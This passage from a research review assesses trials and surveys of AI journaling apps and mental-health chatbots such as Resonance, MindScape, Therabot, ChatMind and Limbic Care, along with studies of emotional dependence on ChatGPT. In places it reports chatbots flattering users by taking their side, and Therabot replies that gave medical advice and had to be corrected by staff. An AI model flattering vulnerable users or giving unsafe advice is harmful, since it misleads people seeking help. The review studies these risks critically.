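A trial of Resonance, an AI journal, used a stricter comparison. When a user describes an event from their day, GPT-4 chooses a positive emotion the user could feel in future. It then suggests an activity to bring about that emotion, drawing on the five most similar memories in the user's journal. If someone has written about a camping trip and their grandfather's telescope, GPT-4 might respond to an entry about a space documentary by suggesting a stargazing picnic. The user imagines the activity for 30 seconds and describes the scene.

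Zulfikar, Chiaravalloti and colleagues (2025), in *Resonance*, randomly assigned people in the US to use this journal or a version without the suggestions and imagined scenes for two weeks. Of the 71 who started, 55 finished. Both groups wrote daily, so the benefits of writing itself should have been similar.

Average depression scores on the PHQ-8 started at 6.11 in both groups. They fell to 4.96 with Resonance and were almost unchanged, at 6.14, with the plain journal. The difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation, close to the largest gains in the Flourish trial. But the researchers tested each group's change separately and found one significant and the other not, which doesn't establish that the two groups changed by different amounts. They also analysed only people who had completed at least 80% of the daily entries, which may have excluded people who dropped out because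 they disliked the suggestions.

Mood before and after each session showed the opposite result. On a five-point scale, positive feeling rose significantly with the plain journal, from 3.30 to 3.44, but only from 3.12 to 3.17 with Resonance. It rose more on days when users thought they were likely to follow the suggestion. Good suggestions might lift mood, or people who are cheering up might find any suggestion more appealing. Nobody checked whether users did the suggested activities.

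Zulfikar and colleagues compare their result to expressive writing, which can hurt at first and help later. The comparison fits poorly because expressive writing hurts by having people write about painful events, while Resonance steers them towards pleasant ones. A simpler explanation may be that the app's suggestions annoyed some users. One found them bossy, and another thought they celebrated small successes far too much.

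As in the GenAI-DBT trial, the text became more positive even though mood hardly changed. LIWC's score for negative emotion words was 1.49 in users' memories and 0.72 in the scenes they imagined, which is unsurprising because Resonance had asked them to imagine something pleasant.

The few other comparisons of this kind don't suggest that adding an LLM improves mood much. In *Large Language Model Agents for Improving Engagement with Behavior Change Interventions* (2024), a small three-week mindfulness study, neither of two LLM features significantly changed positive or negative affect. One of them, an agent called Mindy, did make people better at observing and describing their experiences.

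### MindScape: what students wrote and what they did

MindScape, the journal that bases its prompts on phone-sensor data, comes closest to steering people by mood. When a user reports a low mood, it has GPT-4 write a prompt about gratitude or self-compassion. *MindScape Study* (Nepal, Pillai and colleagues, 2024) tested the journal for eight weeks with 20 students at Dartmouth College. For the first six weeks the prompts drew on each student's data, and for the last two everyone got the same open question about what was on their mind.

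Over the first six weeks, positive affect rose by 7% and negative affect fell by 11%. Loneliness fell by 6%, which the researchers count as significant at *p* = .07. Scores on the PHQ-4, a short screen for anxiety and depression that runs from 0 to 12, fell by about a quarter of a point per week.

These figures are weak evidence that MindScape works, because every student used it and some would have improved anyway. The results are also inconsistent, since the before-and-after surveys showed a significant change in negative affect but the weekly surveys did not. Scores for "positive relations with others", meaning warm and trusting relationships, fell significantly, by 13%. Some students said that prompts about their lack of social contact led them to call friends, but the same prompts might make a person feel worse about their friendships. With 20 people and dozens of comparisons, the decline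 could also be due to chance.

In August 2026, *Not All Nudges Land* reanalysed the MindScape data to test whether journaling changed students' behaviour. It covers 369 entries from the first six weeks. An LLM classified each entry by whether it stated an intention to change, and the researchers compared phone-sensor readings from the three days before the entry with those from the three days after. For example, if a student had written about walking, more walking afterwards counted as an improvement.

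Behaviours that depend on other people improved least. Conversations in places that serve food improved in 22% of cases, visits to fraternity and sorority houses in 15%, and phone calls in 25% to 31%, compared with 58% for walking and 63% for incoming text messages. The researchers conclude that a prompt can do little to change behaviour that requires someone else's cooperation.

This is plausible, but their scoring method may explain part of the pattern. An entry counted as an improvement only if the later average was better, so a student who visited no fraternity house in either period counted as a failure. Any rare activity would tend to score badly under this rule. Cycling and gym visits, which students can do alone, improved in only 12.5% and 20% of cases, while incoming messages, which depend on other people, had the highest rate.

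Across all behaviours, 46% of entries preceded an improvement. If journaling had no effect and behaviour varied from day to day, the rate would be below half, depending on how often behaviour stayed the same. The researchers didn't compare these results with days when students wrote nothing, so the analysis can't show that the prompts changed any behaviour. They suggest that journaling could still help over two months without changing behaviour in the three days after an entry.

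The findings about what people wrote matter more for apps that try to elicit constructive content. No feature of the text predicted improvement overall, and entries that stated an intention did no better than the rest. Some behaviours were exceptions. For incoming messages, all eight entries that stated an intention preceded an improvement, compared with 52% of those that didn't. Among all entries that stated an intention, those followed by improvement were longer, with a median of 45 words against 25.5. But the LLM's ratings of how concrete, well planned and emotionally engaged these entries were didn't distinguish those followed by improvement from the others.

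The prompts did change what students wrote. About half of the entries stated an intention when the prompt invited a goal or plan, compared with 9% when the prompt was open-ended. An app could therefore collect many more plans by asking for them and report this as progress, even if its users' behaviour did not change. The LLM's labels matched the researchers' on only about 70% of a sample of 30 entries, and errors of that size could hide a modest link between plans and behaviour.

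### Do rewards for positive entries teach people to hide bad feelings?

If an app praises cheerful entries and answers sad ones with a gratitude prompt, users may learn to leave the sad parts out. Their charts would improve while they felt the same, or felt worse because they had nowhere to be honest. *Reflective Agency* argues more broadly that AI journals shape people's understanding of themselves as well as record it. Its evidence is a feature analysis of six journaling apps, which can show what the apps encourage but not how users respond.

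The first design of Jo, an early phone journal, asked users to record only positive moments so that they would notice more of them. Users objected strongly, and told Li and colleagues that they needed to understand what made them unhappy as much as what made them happy. The next version accepted both kinds of moment, but its summary charts still used only positive experiences, and it suggested similar activities only after positive ones.

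People noticed the restriction and disliked it, but their objections don't show that it harmed them. Jo's four-week study can't show whether it did, because it tested the later version.

Research on writing gives some reason to think that accepting bad feelings works better than avoiding them. Rude, Lantrip and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing elusive expressive writing effects*, added instructions to accept one's emotions to the usual expressive writing task, and outcomes improved. Lee, Kim and Lim (2023), in *Do expressive writing interventions have positive effects on Koreans?*, point out that expressive writing works by bringing out suppressed thoughts, so it might affect people differently in cultures where suppressing emotion is more common. The effects of an app that discourages negative entries could also vary between cultures, but the trials of Flourish, Resonance, MindScape and Jo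 all took place in the US.

Journaling prompts can encourage constructive content without requiring it to be happy. In *Breaking Negative Cycles*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2026) had 20 people record their regrets and unmet wishes by voice for 15 days. Participants then imagined how each situation could have gone differently and made a plan for the next time. Their coping flexibility, the ability to switch to another way of coping when one isn't working, improved over the study. The half who received detailed prompts about managing emotions made more concrete plans and carried out more of them than those who received a single open prompt. The study had no control group without the journal, and the researchers chose people whose regrets concerned something they could at least partly control, so participants could plan for a next time in a way that someone grieving a death cannot.

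The MindScape study comes closest to directly checking for suppression. Its surveys of how students regulated their emotions showed no meaningful change after six weeks. The students' writing, however, points to a possible drawback of the personalised prompts. Emotional words scored 5.84 in answers to those prompts and 8.17 in answers to the open question, although the overall tone was about equally positive in both. One student found it easier to choose a topic with a prompt but wasn't sure of reaching the same feelings as in a free-form journal. The difference in scores suggests that a prompt can make writing less emotional without making it more cheerful, which a chart of positive and negative tone wouldn't show. But the open question always came last, when fewer students were still writing, so the difference may have other causes.

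Flourish rewards people with a longer streak for completing an entry, whatever its tone, so it doesn't directly test the effect of rewarding positive entries. If it had taught students to play down bad feelings, their reported negative affect might have fallen compared with the waitlist group's, but it did not. However, the surveys were separate from the app, and students might answer a survey honestly and still write cheerful entries for Sunnie.

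Some existing trials test related questions. Liu and colleagues list a 24-day field experiment that compared people who used an LLM chatbot to name their emotions precisely with a control group, but it did not test rewards for pleasant feelings. None of these trials randomly varied whether an app rewarded only positive entries or any entry, and MindScape's gratitude prompts for low moods were not compared with prompts about the low mood itself.

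A direct test would compare two groups using the same journal, one praised for positive entries and the other for any entry. In a separate survey that the app couldn't use, both groups would rate their mood and list each day's good and bad events. If the group praised for positive entries left more of its bad days out of the journal, and its private mood ratings were no better, the praise would have taught people to hide how they felt. If its private ratings improved as well, the objection would be much weaker. The researchers would also need to continue the survey after the praise stopped, since people might keep leaving things out.

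## Clinical trials: effects on depression and anxiety

Trials in people with symptoms are a better test of whether a chatbot can relieve depression or anxiety than trials in healthy students. Clinical trials usually measure depression with the PHQ-9 and anxiety with the GAD-7, a seven-question scale that runs from 0 to 21. Most of the chatbots in these trials were scripted, meaning their replies came from text people had written in advance. Fewer trials have tested LLM chatbots, which generate their replies, and results for one kind may not apply to the other.

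### Scripted chatbots

Woebot, the best-known scripted chatbot, taught cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people question unhelpful thoughts and change what they do. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (Im and Woo, 2025) summarises its first trial, a two-week study of 70 US college students. Depression fell more in the Woebot group than in the group given an e-book (*d* = 0.44), but there was no significant difference in anxiety. The app closed in 2025 and appears to have relied on scripts until then, according to *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*.

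*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) pooled ten trials of CBT chatbots with 1,301 participants. Only two of the ten chatbots generated their own replies. At the end of treatment, people who had used a chatbot had lower depression scores than the comparison groups (*d* = −0.40). The 95% interval, the range of average effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from −0.62 to −0.17. If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average benefit is 2 points.

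Anxiety hardly differed between groups in the eight trials that measured it (*d* = −0.03, interval −0.15 to 0.09). The interval excludes even a small average benefit of 0.2. Yuan and colleagues point out that only one trial included exposure, a standard treatment for anxiety in which people gradually face what they fear.

The results for depression varied widely. A 16-week trial with 63 Chinese students found a very large benefit (−0.95), while the largest trial, with 487 young adults in Malawi, found almost none (−0.07). Chance would explain only about a third of the variation between the ten results (*I*² = 68%). The researchers' prediction interval for a new trial of the same general kind runs from −1.09 (a large benefit) to +0.30 (a small harm).

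Small trials also raise the average benefit, because the method behind the −0.40 gives them nearly as much weight as large ones. The paper's subgroup averages appear to be weighted by each trial's precision instead, and together they imply an overall effect of about −0.26. Yuan and colleagues found signs that smaller trials reported larger benefits, which can happen when small trials with disappointing results go unpublished. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

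They also report a larger benefit for younger adults (−0.58) than for middle-aged ones (−0.17). However, they seem to have grouped the Malawi trial with the middle-aged adults, although their table lists its participants as 18 to 29 years old. Moving it to the younger group would change the averages to roughly −0.25 and −0.28, and the age difference would disappear.

*The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the two kinds of chatbot separately. Across 15 studies, rule-based chatbots had a small effect on depression (0.27, interval 0.02 to 0.51, where positive numbers mean improvement) and no significant effect on anxiety. LLM chatbots had a higher estimated effect on depression (0.41), but the interval, −0.73 to 1.55, includes both serious harm and a very large benefit, so the pooled data provide almost no evidence about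 whether they help. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of studies in adolescents and young adults, likewise found a benefit for depression overall but not a significant one for generative chatbots.

### What the 16% figure counts

The widely repeated claim that only 16% of LLM interventions for mental health have been tested for clinical efficacy comes from a systematic review of 160 chatbot studies published between 2020 and 2024. The review distinguished three stages of testing: bench tests of the technology, pilot tests of whether people will use it, and clinical tests of whether symptoms improve. Among studies of LLM chatbots, 16% included a clinical test and 77% were still in early validation.

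The 16% figure is therefore a share of studies, not of chatbots. A single chatbot with five bench tests and one clinical trial would count as five early studies and one clinical study. Trials with negative results also count as clinical tests, so 16% is not the share of chatbots that worked. The review's coverage also ends before the main LLM trials were published, starting with Therabot in 2025.

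### Therabot

Therabot is an LLM chatbot from Dartmouth College, trained on expert-written dialogues based on CBT. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau randomly assigned 210 US adults to Therabot or a waitlist. The participants had major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The app prompted the Therabot group to use it daily for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four.

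The Therabot group improved more at both four and eight weeks. Im and Woo report effect sizes of about 0.85 for depression, 0.84 for anxiety and 0.82 for concerns about eating and weight, all large. They also report a 51% fall in depression symptoms, but that before-and-after figure includes any natural recovery.

These effects are about twice the average for depression in the CBT meta-analysis, and the anxiety result is especially unusual. Participants had more serious symptoms and used the app a lot, sending 260 messages on average and spending more than six hours with it, which may partly explain the results. Comparing Therabot with a waitlist may also have inflated the effects, and Heinz and colleagues call for a trial against an active alternative.

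Staff also monitored the participants. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, including some that gave medical advice. The results therefore apply to a supervised chatbot, not an unsupervised app. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) quotes Nicholas Jacobson, one of the researchers, as saying there is "no replacement for in-person care". The results don't carry over to companion chatbots either. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) quotes Heinz and colleagues, who note that developers haven't trained or evaluated those chatbots to treat clinical symptoms.

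### The same improvement against two comparison groups

In the ten trials in the CBT meta-analysis, chatbots had a larger advantage over books (0.53) than over waitlists (0.19). Treatments normally look better against a waitlist than against an active comparison, so other differences between the trials probably explain this result. Four of the five book trials had young, mostly student participants, and the Malawi trial supplies about 60% of the weight among the waitlist trials. Without it, the advantage over waitlists would be about 0.37. Isolating the effect of the comparison group requires a single trial with both a waitlist and an active comparison.

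Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) reported such a trial in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. They enrolled 185 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment and analysed the 147 who properly completed the first survey. One group had access to ChatMind, an LLM chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, which asks what a person wants to change and helps them find a small step towards it. A second group talked to ChatGPT, mostly the GPT-4o model, about whatever was bothering them. Both groups were told to complete nine sessions in three weeks. The third group, in effect a waitlist, only answered surveys and got ChatMind afterwards.

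The researchers' statistical model gives these changes in depression:

| Group | Change in PHQ-9 score | ChatMind's advantage over this group |
|---|---|---|
| ChatMind | −2.0 | |
| ChatGPT | −1.8 | 0.2 points (*d* = 0.03) |
| Surveys only | +0.6 | 2.7 points (*d* = 0.47) |

ChatMind's users improved by two points in both comparisons. This was a nearly moderate benefit compared with receiving nothing, but almost no benefit compared with using ChatGPT. Without the ChatGPT comparison, ChatMind's makers could have credited its therapeutic method with an improvement that a general chatbot also produced. The trial was small, though, and doesn't prove the two chatbots equally effective, since the interval for the difference between them runs from an advantage of 0.46 for ChatMind to one of 0.39 for ChatGPT.

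Even the benefit over surveys alone is uncertain. Its *p* value was .046 after correction for multiple tests, but the researchers used a one-sided test, which counts only results in the direction they predicted. A two-sided test would give about .09. Neither chatbot showed a significant benefit on a second depression questionnaire or on the measures of anxiety and wellbeing. The 2.7-point advantage is also smaller than the 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues use as the smallest meaningful difference.

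Many participants dropped out, but the paper gives conflicting figures. According to the text, 60% to 65% of each group answered the final survey, but a table lists 34% for ChatMind, 53% for ChatGPT and 56% for surveys only. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. The researchers suspect that ChatMind's rigid format and the promo code needed to open it discouraged people. They recorded no adverse events.

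The relevant comparison depends on the user's alternatives. Jacobson says that for every available provider in the United States, there are on average 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety alone. For someone who would otherwise get no help, the relevant comparison is with a waitlist. Someone deciding whether to pay for a specialised app needs to know whether it works better than ChatGPT or a free workbook.

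### Limbic Care against a workbook

*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest trials of an LLM chatbot so far. Limbic, a British company, randomly assigned 540 US adults with raised symptoms of depression or anxiety to use either its app, Limbic Care, or a digital workbook for six weeks. Both covered the same CBT material. The workbook presented it as text, images and boxes to fill in, while the app's chatbot talked users through the exercises and offered emotional support.

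The app group opened the app 9.6 times on average and spent 61 minutes with it, while the workbook group opened theirs 3.9 times and spent 16 minutes. Yet depression scores fell by 2.67 points with the app and 2.68 with the workbook. Anxiety scores fell by 2.46 and 3.13 points respectively, and the rates of improvement did not differ significantly. About 83% of each group answered the final survey, so dropout is less of a problem here than in the ChatMind trial.

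The app's effect on depression was 0.65 when measured from before to after, which is more than moderate, but close to zero when compared with the workbook. The workbook group's improvement is also hard to credit to the workbook, since 16 minutes over six weeks is very little therapy. Because the researchers had selected people with raised symptoms, much of the improvement may be natural recovery.

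McFadyen and colleagues found that people who spent longer with either the app or the workbook improved faster, and they take this as a sign that the material helped. But people who are recovering may also find it easier to keep up with exercises. A waitlist group would have helped to separate the two explanations.

About 37% of app users and 38% of workbook users reported a new physical or mental health problem, whether or not it was related to the trial. None was serious by the trial's standard. But the researchers excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves, so we can't tell from this trial how safe the app is for them.

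Yuan and colleagues repeated their search in August 2026 but included neither the Limbic Care trial nor the Therabot trial, although both tested CBT chatbots in adults with symptoms. Counting Limbic Care's result as zero would lower the average benefit for depression from 0.40 to about 0.35, by a rough calculation. Adding Therabot's result would raise it again.

### Chatbots compared with people

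In *Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline*, Chen, Lam and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 124 parents in Hong Kong to contact either a chatbot or a nurse. Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell from 5.1 to 3.7 in the chatbot group and from 5.5 to 4.8 in the nurse group, and the difference between these changes could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues call the two services comparable, but a trial this small could easily miss a real difference. All 62 people in the chatbot group answered the second questionnaire, compared with only 41 of 62 in the nurse group.

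The comparison also provides little evidence about therapy. The chatbot drew on information about COVID-19 vaccination, government rules and health care, and most participants had few symptoms. Participants were supposed to fill in the second PHQ-9 immediately after a single contact, but the questionnaire covers the previous two weeks. A lower score minutes later may mean that people judged nearly the same two weeks more positively.

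Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a Nature Medicine study in which Limbic compared its system with human therapists. The 227 participants had symptoms of depression or anxiety, and each had one text-based CBT session. Limbic's system got higher ratings than the therapists did. But the ratings cover only the quality of a single session, and a highly rated session may not reduce symptoms over the following months. Heinz and colleagues propose comparing Therabot with in-person therapy of similar length, which would be a more direct test.

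### Switching the feedback off

When a chatbot reduces depression, all of the benefit might come from the exercises, the regular routine or the LLM's general skill rather than from sentiment analysis. The clearest test would give two groups the same chatbot and exercises but remove the sentiment score from one group's version. Lee and colleagues made this comparison for PromptSense but did not measure symptoms. None of the clinical trials described here made it, though two came fairly close.

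*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of Woebot. For two weeks in late 2023, 160 US adults used either a scripted version or one in which an LLM wrote some of the replies. Both versions identified the user's mood, then directed people in a bad mood to an exercise on negative thoughts and invited people in a good mood to write about gratitude. The trial therefore varied how Woebot wrote some of its replies, but both groups received responses based on their mood.

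The trial still tested whether it makes a difference to users when a chatbot understands them better. Users confirmed that the LLM version had understood their problem 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the scripted one. Yet average satisfaction was 23.5 out of 32 with the LLM version and 24.0 with the scripted one, and users felt an equally strong bond with both. The trial reported no symptom scores, so it can't show whether better understanding reduces depression.

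Woebot's own staff ran the study and reported no serious adverse events. They checked 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke their safety rules, such as the ban on medical advice. But the rules didn't cover unsuitable attempts at empathy, such as one reply that told a hungover user that drinking too much can mean "having a good time and creating memories".

The other trial is much larger and did measure symptoms. In *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes* (So, 2026), researchers randomly assigned 1,187 Japanese adults to a six-week online CBT course with automated feedback, the same course without it, or a waitlist. Each week, participants in the course groups wrote down an upsetting situation, their thoughts and their feelings. In the feedback version, software compared the text with 28,718 earlier records. An animated character then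 responded with sympathy and a matching facial expression, and the program suggested ways to improve the answers. In the plain version, the character kept a neutral face and gave replies such as "Uh-huh". Participants in both course groups didn't know which version they had.

| Group | PHQ-9 at the start | Week 7 | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course with feedback | 8.8 | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| Course without feedback | 8.7 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
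| Waitlist | 8.8 | 8.3 | 7.9 |

The feedback did not improve depression. Scores were slightly lower without it, though not significantly, and the feedback version is unlikely to have an advantage of more than about half a point. Neither version of the course did clearly better than the waitlist, whose members improved by almost a point without a course. If the course itself barely worked, the feedback had little benefit to add to. Many participants also had mild symptoms or did few of the exercises.

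This is strong evidence about one program, but an LLM might do better. The program looked up patterns in old records, and the trial probably began around 2015, judging by its ethics approval number. The trial also switched off the sympathetic replies and the practical advice together, so even a clear difference would not have shown what responding to feelings contributes.

The feedback did keep more people in the course. By week six, a little over 40% of the feedback group were still doing the weekly exercise, compared with about 30% of the plain group. According to So, the sympathetic replies were responsible, because people who received one in the first week had about ten times the odds of continuing. But the program could send these replies only to people who had done the exercise, and only about half of the participants did it in week one. The tenfold difference may therefore mostly reflect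 whether people had started the course. The gap between the two randomly assigned groups is better evidence that feedback keeps people coming back, although it did not make them less depressed in this trial.

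## Surveys, usage records and longer studies: who comes to depend on these apps

People may keep using an app that does little for their symptoms, as in So's trial, and some may continue because they find it hard to stop. Short trials can't easily detect this because researchers usually tell participants how often to use the app. Surveys, company records and year-long studies cover people who decide that for themselves.

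### Who asks chatbots for support

In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 young people in November 2025 and estimated that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked an AI chatbot for mental health advice at least once. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 briefing from the US Congress's audit office, opens by reporting that nearly a fifth did so in 2025, but the survey's estimate also includes people who had done so only before then.

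Use is growing, but mostly among people who ask occasionally. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) puts use at 19.2%, up from 13.1% a year earlier. About two thirds of users in the earlier survey asked at least monthly, according to Brown University School of Public Health (2025), compared with 43% in the later one. The share of all young people who asked at least monthly was therefore roughly 9% in the first survey and 8% in the second. AJMC (2026), a health-care news site, reports that 5.8% of users asked daily or nearly so, which is about 1% of all young people and only roughly 11 people in the sample.

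Girls and women had about twice the odds of using chatbots this way as boys and men. Young people who had recently discussed their mental health with a doctor had nearly twice the odds of those who hadn't, so chatbots also reach people who already have care. Most users (63%) had told nobody about it.

Estimates for adults depend heavily on the question asked. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support. Among adults under 30 it was one in five, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. Only about half of US adults use chatbots at all, so about a fifth of chatbot users use them for emotional support.

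*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study with a higher figure, in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had sought mental health help from it. Among users in severe distress, almost half had. Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* gives 53.6%, from a December 2025 survey of 507 adults. That survey asked about managing "stress, anxiety, or other mental health needs", so someone who used a chatbot to plan a stressful week might have answered yes to its question and no to Pew's.

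### Why "helpful" is a weak measure

About 92% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for advice called it somewhat or very helpful. RAND warns that this may reflect the chatbots' flattery more than the quality of the advice. Cheng and colleagues' experiments support the warning, since participants preferred replies that took their side. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the young people would have felt just as good after talking to a friend or waiting a day. The high rating also doesn't rule out dependence, because a person who depended on a chatbot would probably call it helpful too.

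People are less positive when asked about other users. In June 2026, 49% of US adults under 30 thought chatbots did more to hurt than to help people who used them for loneliness, while 23% thought they helped more, according to Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*. This age group uses chatbots the most for emotional support. But these opinions don't measure what happens to users either.

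### What counts as dependence

Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort so much that stopping is distressing or other relationships suffer. Frequent use alone doesn't qualify, so someone who writes in an AI journal every night but happily goes without it on a two-week holiday isn't dependent.

Attachment to a chatbot is different from dependence on it. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) explains that people become attached to a partner who seems safe and reliable, as they do to friends. In a five-week experiment in 2024, people who used a chatbot daily for social and emotional conversations grew more attached to it but reported no increase in dependence.

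Dependence is harder to separate from the benefit of a continuing treatment. A person whose low mood returns after they stop using a helpful app has lost a benefit, as they might after stopping therapy too early, but they may report the same distress as someone who is dependent. To tell the two apart, it helps to know whether the person feels worse than before they started, can cut down when they want to, and still sees their friends.

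Researchers mostly measure dependence with questionnaires. The ADS-9 has nine items about needing the chatbot and feeling distressed when separated from it, which are averaged into a score from 1 to 5. Another scale measures problematic use, which *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) defines as use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of life. The scale's items cover problems such as lost sleep, hiding use from others and preoccupation with the chatbot.

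Companies can also look for signs of dependence in conversations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* describes 25 classifiers, each a question that an LLM answers with yes, no or unsure. Five broad classifiers check a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use or possible dependence. If one of these is positive, the system runs related, narrower classifiers, which check things like whether the user is seeking support or the chatbot is using a pet name like "honey".

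Like sentiment scores, these results describe only the words. The researchers checked each classifier against a small set of examples. They counted a conversation as positive if any message triggered the classifier, so longer conversations produce more false alarms.

### The four-week ChatGPT trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI tested whether a chatbot's design affects dependence. They asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 981 completed the study.

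The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, which was warmer and more expressive. They also randomly assigned people to get a personal question each day, get an impersonal one, or talk about anything. This made nine groups of about 109 people each.

The table compares some of these groups. The minutes are simple averages. The other figures are regression coefficients, adjusted for daily minutes, age, sex and earlier scores. A negative number is an improvement.

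| Comparison | Minutes per day | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | +1.21 | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | +1.81 | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal questions instead of free choice | −0.90 | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

The clearest result is the effect on time spent with ChatGPT. People who used the engaging voice spent 6.16 minutes a day with it, 42% more than the 4.35 minutes spent by people who used text.

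The differences in dependence are small and harder to interpret. Fang and colleagues first measured dependence after people had used their version of the chatbot for a week, so the analysis misses any earlier change. It also compares people as if they had spent equal time with the chatbot, although the voices led people to spend longer. If extra time increases dependence, an engaging voice could reduce dependence for a given amount of use and still increase it overall.

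The trial's personal questions were the closest to an AI journal. One asked ChatGPT to help the person reflect on what they were most grateful for. People who got these questions ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but slightly less dependent. Both differences faded among people who used ChatGPT for longer each day. So the trial gives little reason to think that writing about feelings by itself creates dependence.

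The trial also tested the feedback loop in a way that Heffner and colleagues' study could not, because the researchers controlled the chatbot's style. The engaging voice sounded happier than the neutral one and used more positive words, according to VADER and a speech classifier. Users disclosed about as much feeling to both voices, so a more positive chatbot doesn't necessarily draw out more emotion. However, how much feeling people express is a separate matter from whether that feeling is positive or negative.

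Across all groups, people became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so these changes could be due to the season or the holidays, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

The study's most alarming findings concern heavy users. People who spent more minutes a day with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier and more dependent, with more problematic use and less contact with other people. However, participants chose how much time to spend rather than being randomly assigned an amount, and whatever led some to spend more may also have made them lonely.

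People who had used companion chatbots before the study also ended it more dependent. So did those who trusted ChatGPT more or saw it as a friend. The researchers asked about trust and friendship only at the end, so these feelings may be part of the dependence rather than its cause.

### What ChatGPT's usage records show

In a parallel study, OpenAI ran the classifiers on more than 3 million real conversations from late 2024 onwards, without anyone reading them. It compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of that mode on at least one day.

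Emotional use was concentrated in a small group, even among about 6,000 English-speaking power users of ChatGPT. For most of them, a typical classifier for emotional signs flagged fewer than 1% of conversations. In the top tenth, the classifiers found these signs regularly, and for a few people in more than half of their conversations. ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users at the time, so a problem that affected one user in a thousand would have affected 400,000 people.

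More than 4,000 users also answered a short survey. Power users were a little more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality, but the difference was smaller than one might expect. The survey included only people who chose to respond to a pop-up.

The researchers followed power users for up to three months and, for those with at least 14 days of use, fitted a line to each person's daily share of emotional conversations. The line was flat or fell slightly for most people and rose for a small group. This is the best available evidence on how real conversations change over time, but it measures how often emotional signs appear, not whether the tone becomes more positive. The researchers also had no information about events in the users' lives, so they couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had caused any of the increases.

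Together, the two studies show that usage records can be misleading. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 real conversations, voice chats triggered most classifiers three to ten times as often as text chats. But when Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to voice or text, text produced more emotional conversations. Perhaps people who want an intimate conversation tend to choose voice, which would explain the higher rates in the records even if voice itself doesn't make conversations more emotional.

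### Who has problems a year later

Suh and colleagues followed up with 114 of the people from the 2024 experiment a year after it ended. At the time of the experiment, participants had said why they used AI: to get things done, for fun, for company or to escape their problems. Those with a stronger motive of any kind tended to report more problematic use a year later. Gender, education, mental health and loneliness didn't reliably predict it, although a sample of 114 could easily miss a modest effect.

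What people used AI for explained more of this link than how often they used it. The risk seemed to come from using it to manage feelings, even among people who had originally wanted only practical help. But this finding is partly circular, because the questionnaire on problematic use lists turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety as a symptom. People who use AI to manage their feelings therefore score higher by definition.

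Suh and colleagues suggest that a gradual shift towards emotional use could serve as an early warning. This might work for a general chatbot, but nearly all use of a wellbeing journaling app is emotional, so the warning would apply to almost everyone. A journaling app would need other signs, such as a user being unable to skip a day or no longer mentioning friends.

### Two weeks with a companion character

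*Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues) followed 102 people in Australia for two weeks. All had used role-play companions before, and none was having psychiatric treatment. For seven days they talked to a character of their choice on a platform modelled on Character.AI, then went seven days without it. Each day of the first week, they picked an emoji for their mood at login, after five minutes of chatting and after ten. They also completed the PHQ-8 at the start, after one week and after two.

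The researchers grouped participants by their initial depression, loneliness and social anxiety. Mood rose within sessions in every group, though not significantly in the 12 people whose main problem was anxiety. That group's daily mood declined over the first six days, but the researchers tested several stretches of days, which makes a chance finding more likely.

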